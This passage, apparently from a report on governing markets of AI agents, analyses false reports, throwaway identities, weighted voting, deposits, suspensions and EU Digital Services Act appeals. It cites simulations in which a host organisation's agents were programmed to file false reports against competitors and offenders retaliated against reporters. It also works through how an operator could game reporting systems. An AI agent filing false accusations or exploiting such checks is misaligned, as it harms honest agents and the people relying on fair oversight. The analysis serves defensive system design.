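Suppose five similar agents share a market and each earns 10 a round. If the network permanently removes one and its customers split equally among the other four, each of the four earns an extra 2.5 a round, and those future earnings are worth 22.5 today. If a false report has a one-in-ten chance of fooling the checker, an operator who files each report under a new identity needs ten attempts on average. At a cost of 1 per attempt, the operator spends an average of 10 to gain 22.5.

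This assumes each attempt has the same chance of success. A checker that has cleared an agent once might keep clearing it on the same evidence, but the operator can change the accusation, and the accused agent does something new every round.

Counting reports without checking them is even riskier. According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. Each user could have 20 reports open at once, so an operator with four accounts could have hidden 20 rival skills until a moderator restored them. ClawHub's current rules don't mention this threshold. Users who abuse reports may face action against their accounts, but that does little to deter an operator using throwaway accounts.

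A network could give newcomers' reports less weight. If a new identity's report counted for 0.1 and a check still required a total of 2/3, the operator would need seven identities to trigger one check. Ten checks would cost 70 if the operator used new identities each time, which is more than the rival's removal is worth. But an honest newcomer who witnessed a fraud would also need six other newcomers to report it. The lower weight is a form of dues, and an operator could escape it by having spare identities file accurate reports in advance.

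Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose something similar for the reports in their ranking system, which describe how well jobs went. The system would give more weight to reports from verified or staked agents and less to those from agents caught misreporting. It would tolerate small discrepancies so that it doesn't penalize honest agents for imprecise measurements. In the knowledge base Johnson designed, every agent keeps a minimum voting weight above zero, and no agent can exceed a maximum. These limits protect newcomers and restrain powerful members as long as each operator has one identity. An operator with hundreds of identities can combine their minimum weights and get around the maximum.

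### When the judge belongs to a competitor

The platform that judges reports may also run agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in their simulated town by dividing ten agents among three organisations. One organisation kept the only record of events and judged every report. In some runs, the researchers programmed it to cheat by filing false reports against the other organisations' agents. It upheld all 55 false reports, punishing an innocent agent each time, and rejected all 42 complaints about its own agents.

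In other runs, each organisation kept and checked its own copy of a signed record. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own confirmed that the record contained the offence. None of the 55 false reports succeeded. The rules almost guarantee this result, so it is little evidence of how well the system would withstand a determined attack. The rule may also fail if organisations are easy to create, because an operator with two organisations could use the second to block every report against the first.

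The agents reacted less predictably to the cheating host. Those from the other two organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. A network of such agents can't rely on its members to notice a corrupt judge and act.

Reporting was also risky for honest agents. Across two of the team's earlier studies, offenders committed 93 crimes against agents that had reported them. Some may not have been revenge, since the main offender attacked other agents too. A network can protect reporters by keeping their names secret, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, but then the accused agent can't point out that a competitor filed the report.

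### Stronger bans make mistakes costlier

In the running example, an honest operator who is falsely removed loses only 1 if new identities are cheap and trusted, about 63 with eleven rounds of dues, and 90 if the ban follows the operator. A ban that follows the operator also makes false reports more profitable, because competitors gain the full 22.5 each only if the victim stays out, and almost nothing if it can return the same afternoon. A network that links bans to real people or companies therefore has to judge reports more carefully than one whose bans are easy to evade.

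Frequent mistakes also weaken deterrence, whether the penalty is a ban or a lost stake. Suppose a permanent ban catches 80% of cheats but also removes 5% of honest agents each round. The risk of wrongful removal lowers the value of an honest agent's place in the market from 90 to about 62. Cheating raises the chance of removal by only 75 percentage points, so the expected loss from it is 0.75 × 62, or about 47, which is less than the gain of 50. Without mistakes, the expected loss was 72. False reports against the most successful agents would do particular damage, because those agents have the most to lose by cheating.

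### Suspensions and reporters' deposits

Ye and Steinhardt tested only permanent removal. They suggest that limiting an agent's activity or visibility, or suspending it temporarily, would be better when the evidence is uncertain, although milder penalties deter less. In the running example, an agent loses 9 from a one-round suspension. With an 80% chance of detection, the suspension deters only cheating that gains 7.2 or less. If a new identity costs 1, a dishonest operator will buy one rather than wait out the suspension.

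A short suspension works better as a first step while someone reviews the evidence. If the network suspends an innocent agent for two rounds and then restores it, the agent loses 17.1 instead of 90. Each of its four competitors gains about 4.3, which is less than the 10 that an operator would have to spend on false reports. A reliable review therefore reduces both the incentive to file false reports and the harm they do. The suspension also stops a guilty agent from harming more victims during the review.

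*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of language-model agents, builds this kind of return into its rules. A public diagram sets out every status an agent can have and how it moves between them. Warnings and suspensions expire automatically, and a fined agent can earn back full status. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), other parties would restrict an agent's standing in proportion to a verified breach and restore it once the operator had put things right. The sanction would attach to a registered legal person, so registering another agent shouldn't remove it.

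A network can also require reporters to pay a deposit, which they lose if the checker clears the accused. If a false report has a one-in-ten chance of gaining the reporter 22.5, it stops being profitable when the deposit reaches 2.5, because the expected loss (0.9 × 2.5) then equals the expected gain (0.1 × 22.5). Taking a new name lets a reporter escape a lower reporting weight, but it doesn't recover a lost deposit.

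But honest witnesses risk the deposit too. If the checker wrongly rejects 30% of accurate reports, each accurate report costs a witness 0.75 on average. The network could compensate witnesses by paying a little over 1 for each upheld report, and raise the deposit slightly to offset the added incentive to invent accusations. Deposits would still discourage witnesses with little money, and a large company could afford to lose many deposits to remove a valuable rival.

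### Reasons and appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to identify traders, also regulates how platforms suspend users. The text published by the Council of the EU requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must also warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded reports or complaints, then stop processing their submissions for a time. In both cases, the platform must consider the number of violations, their share of the person's activity, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent.

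Weighing a reporter's share of unfounded reports resembles RepVote and has the same weakness. Most reports of illegal content should include a name and an email address, but one operator can supply many of each. The Act's check is stronger for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority. A national regulator grants each organisation this status and can withdraw it for inaccurate reporting, so an organisation that loses it can't regain it just by opening another account.

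A platform that suspends or closes an account over the user's content must give specific reasons and say whether it used automated tools. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. Users can also take the dispute to an approved outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't force the platform to comply. A 90-day wait might harm an agent that trades every hour as much as a permanent ban would.

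Many appeals succeed. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. These rates don't show how often platforms make mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Users also win some cases on procedural grounds. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) describes many decisions that users won by default because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content. It also calls on platforms to ensure that users can challenge account suspensions.

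The Act leaves gaps for networks of agents. Small platforms must give reasons for penalties but are exempt from the rules on complaints and suspensions. The rules on reasons and appeals cover penalties for illegal or prohibited content, so they fit an agent that posted a false advertisement better than one that took payment and never delivered.

The rights also belong to people and companies, not to agents. A platform owes an explanation only if it has the user's electronic contact details, so an operator who joined with only a cryptocurrency wallet may never learn why their agent was removed. Networks could let such operators appeal if they identify themselves.
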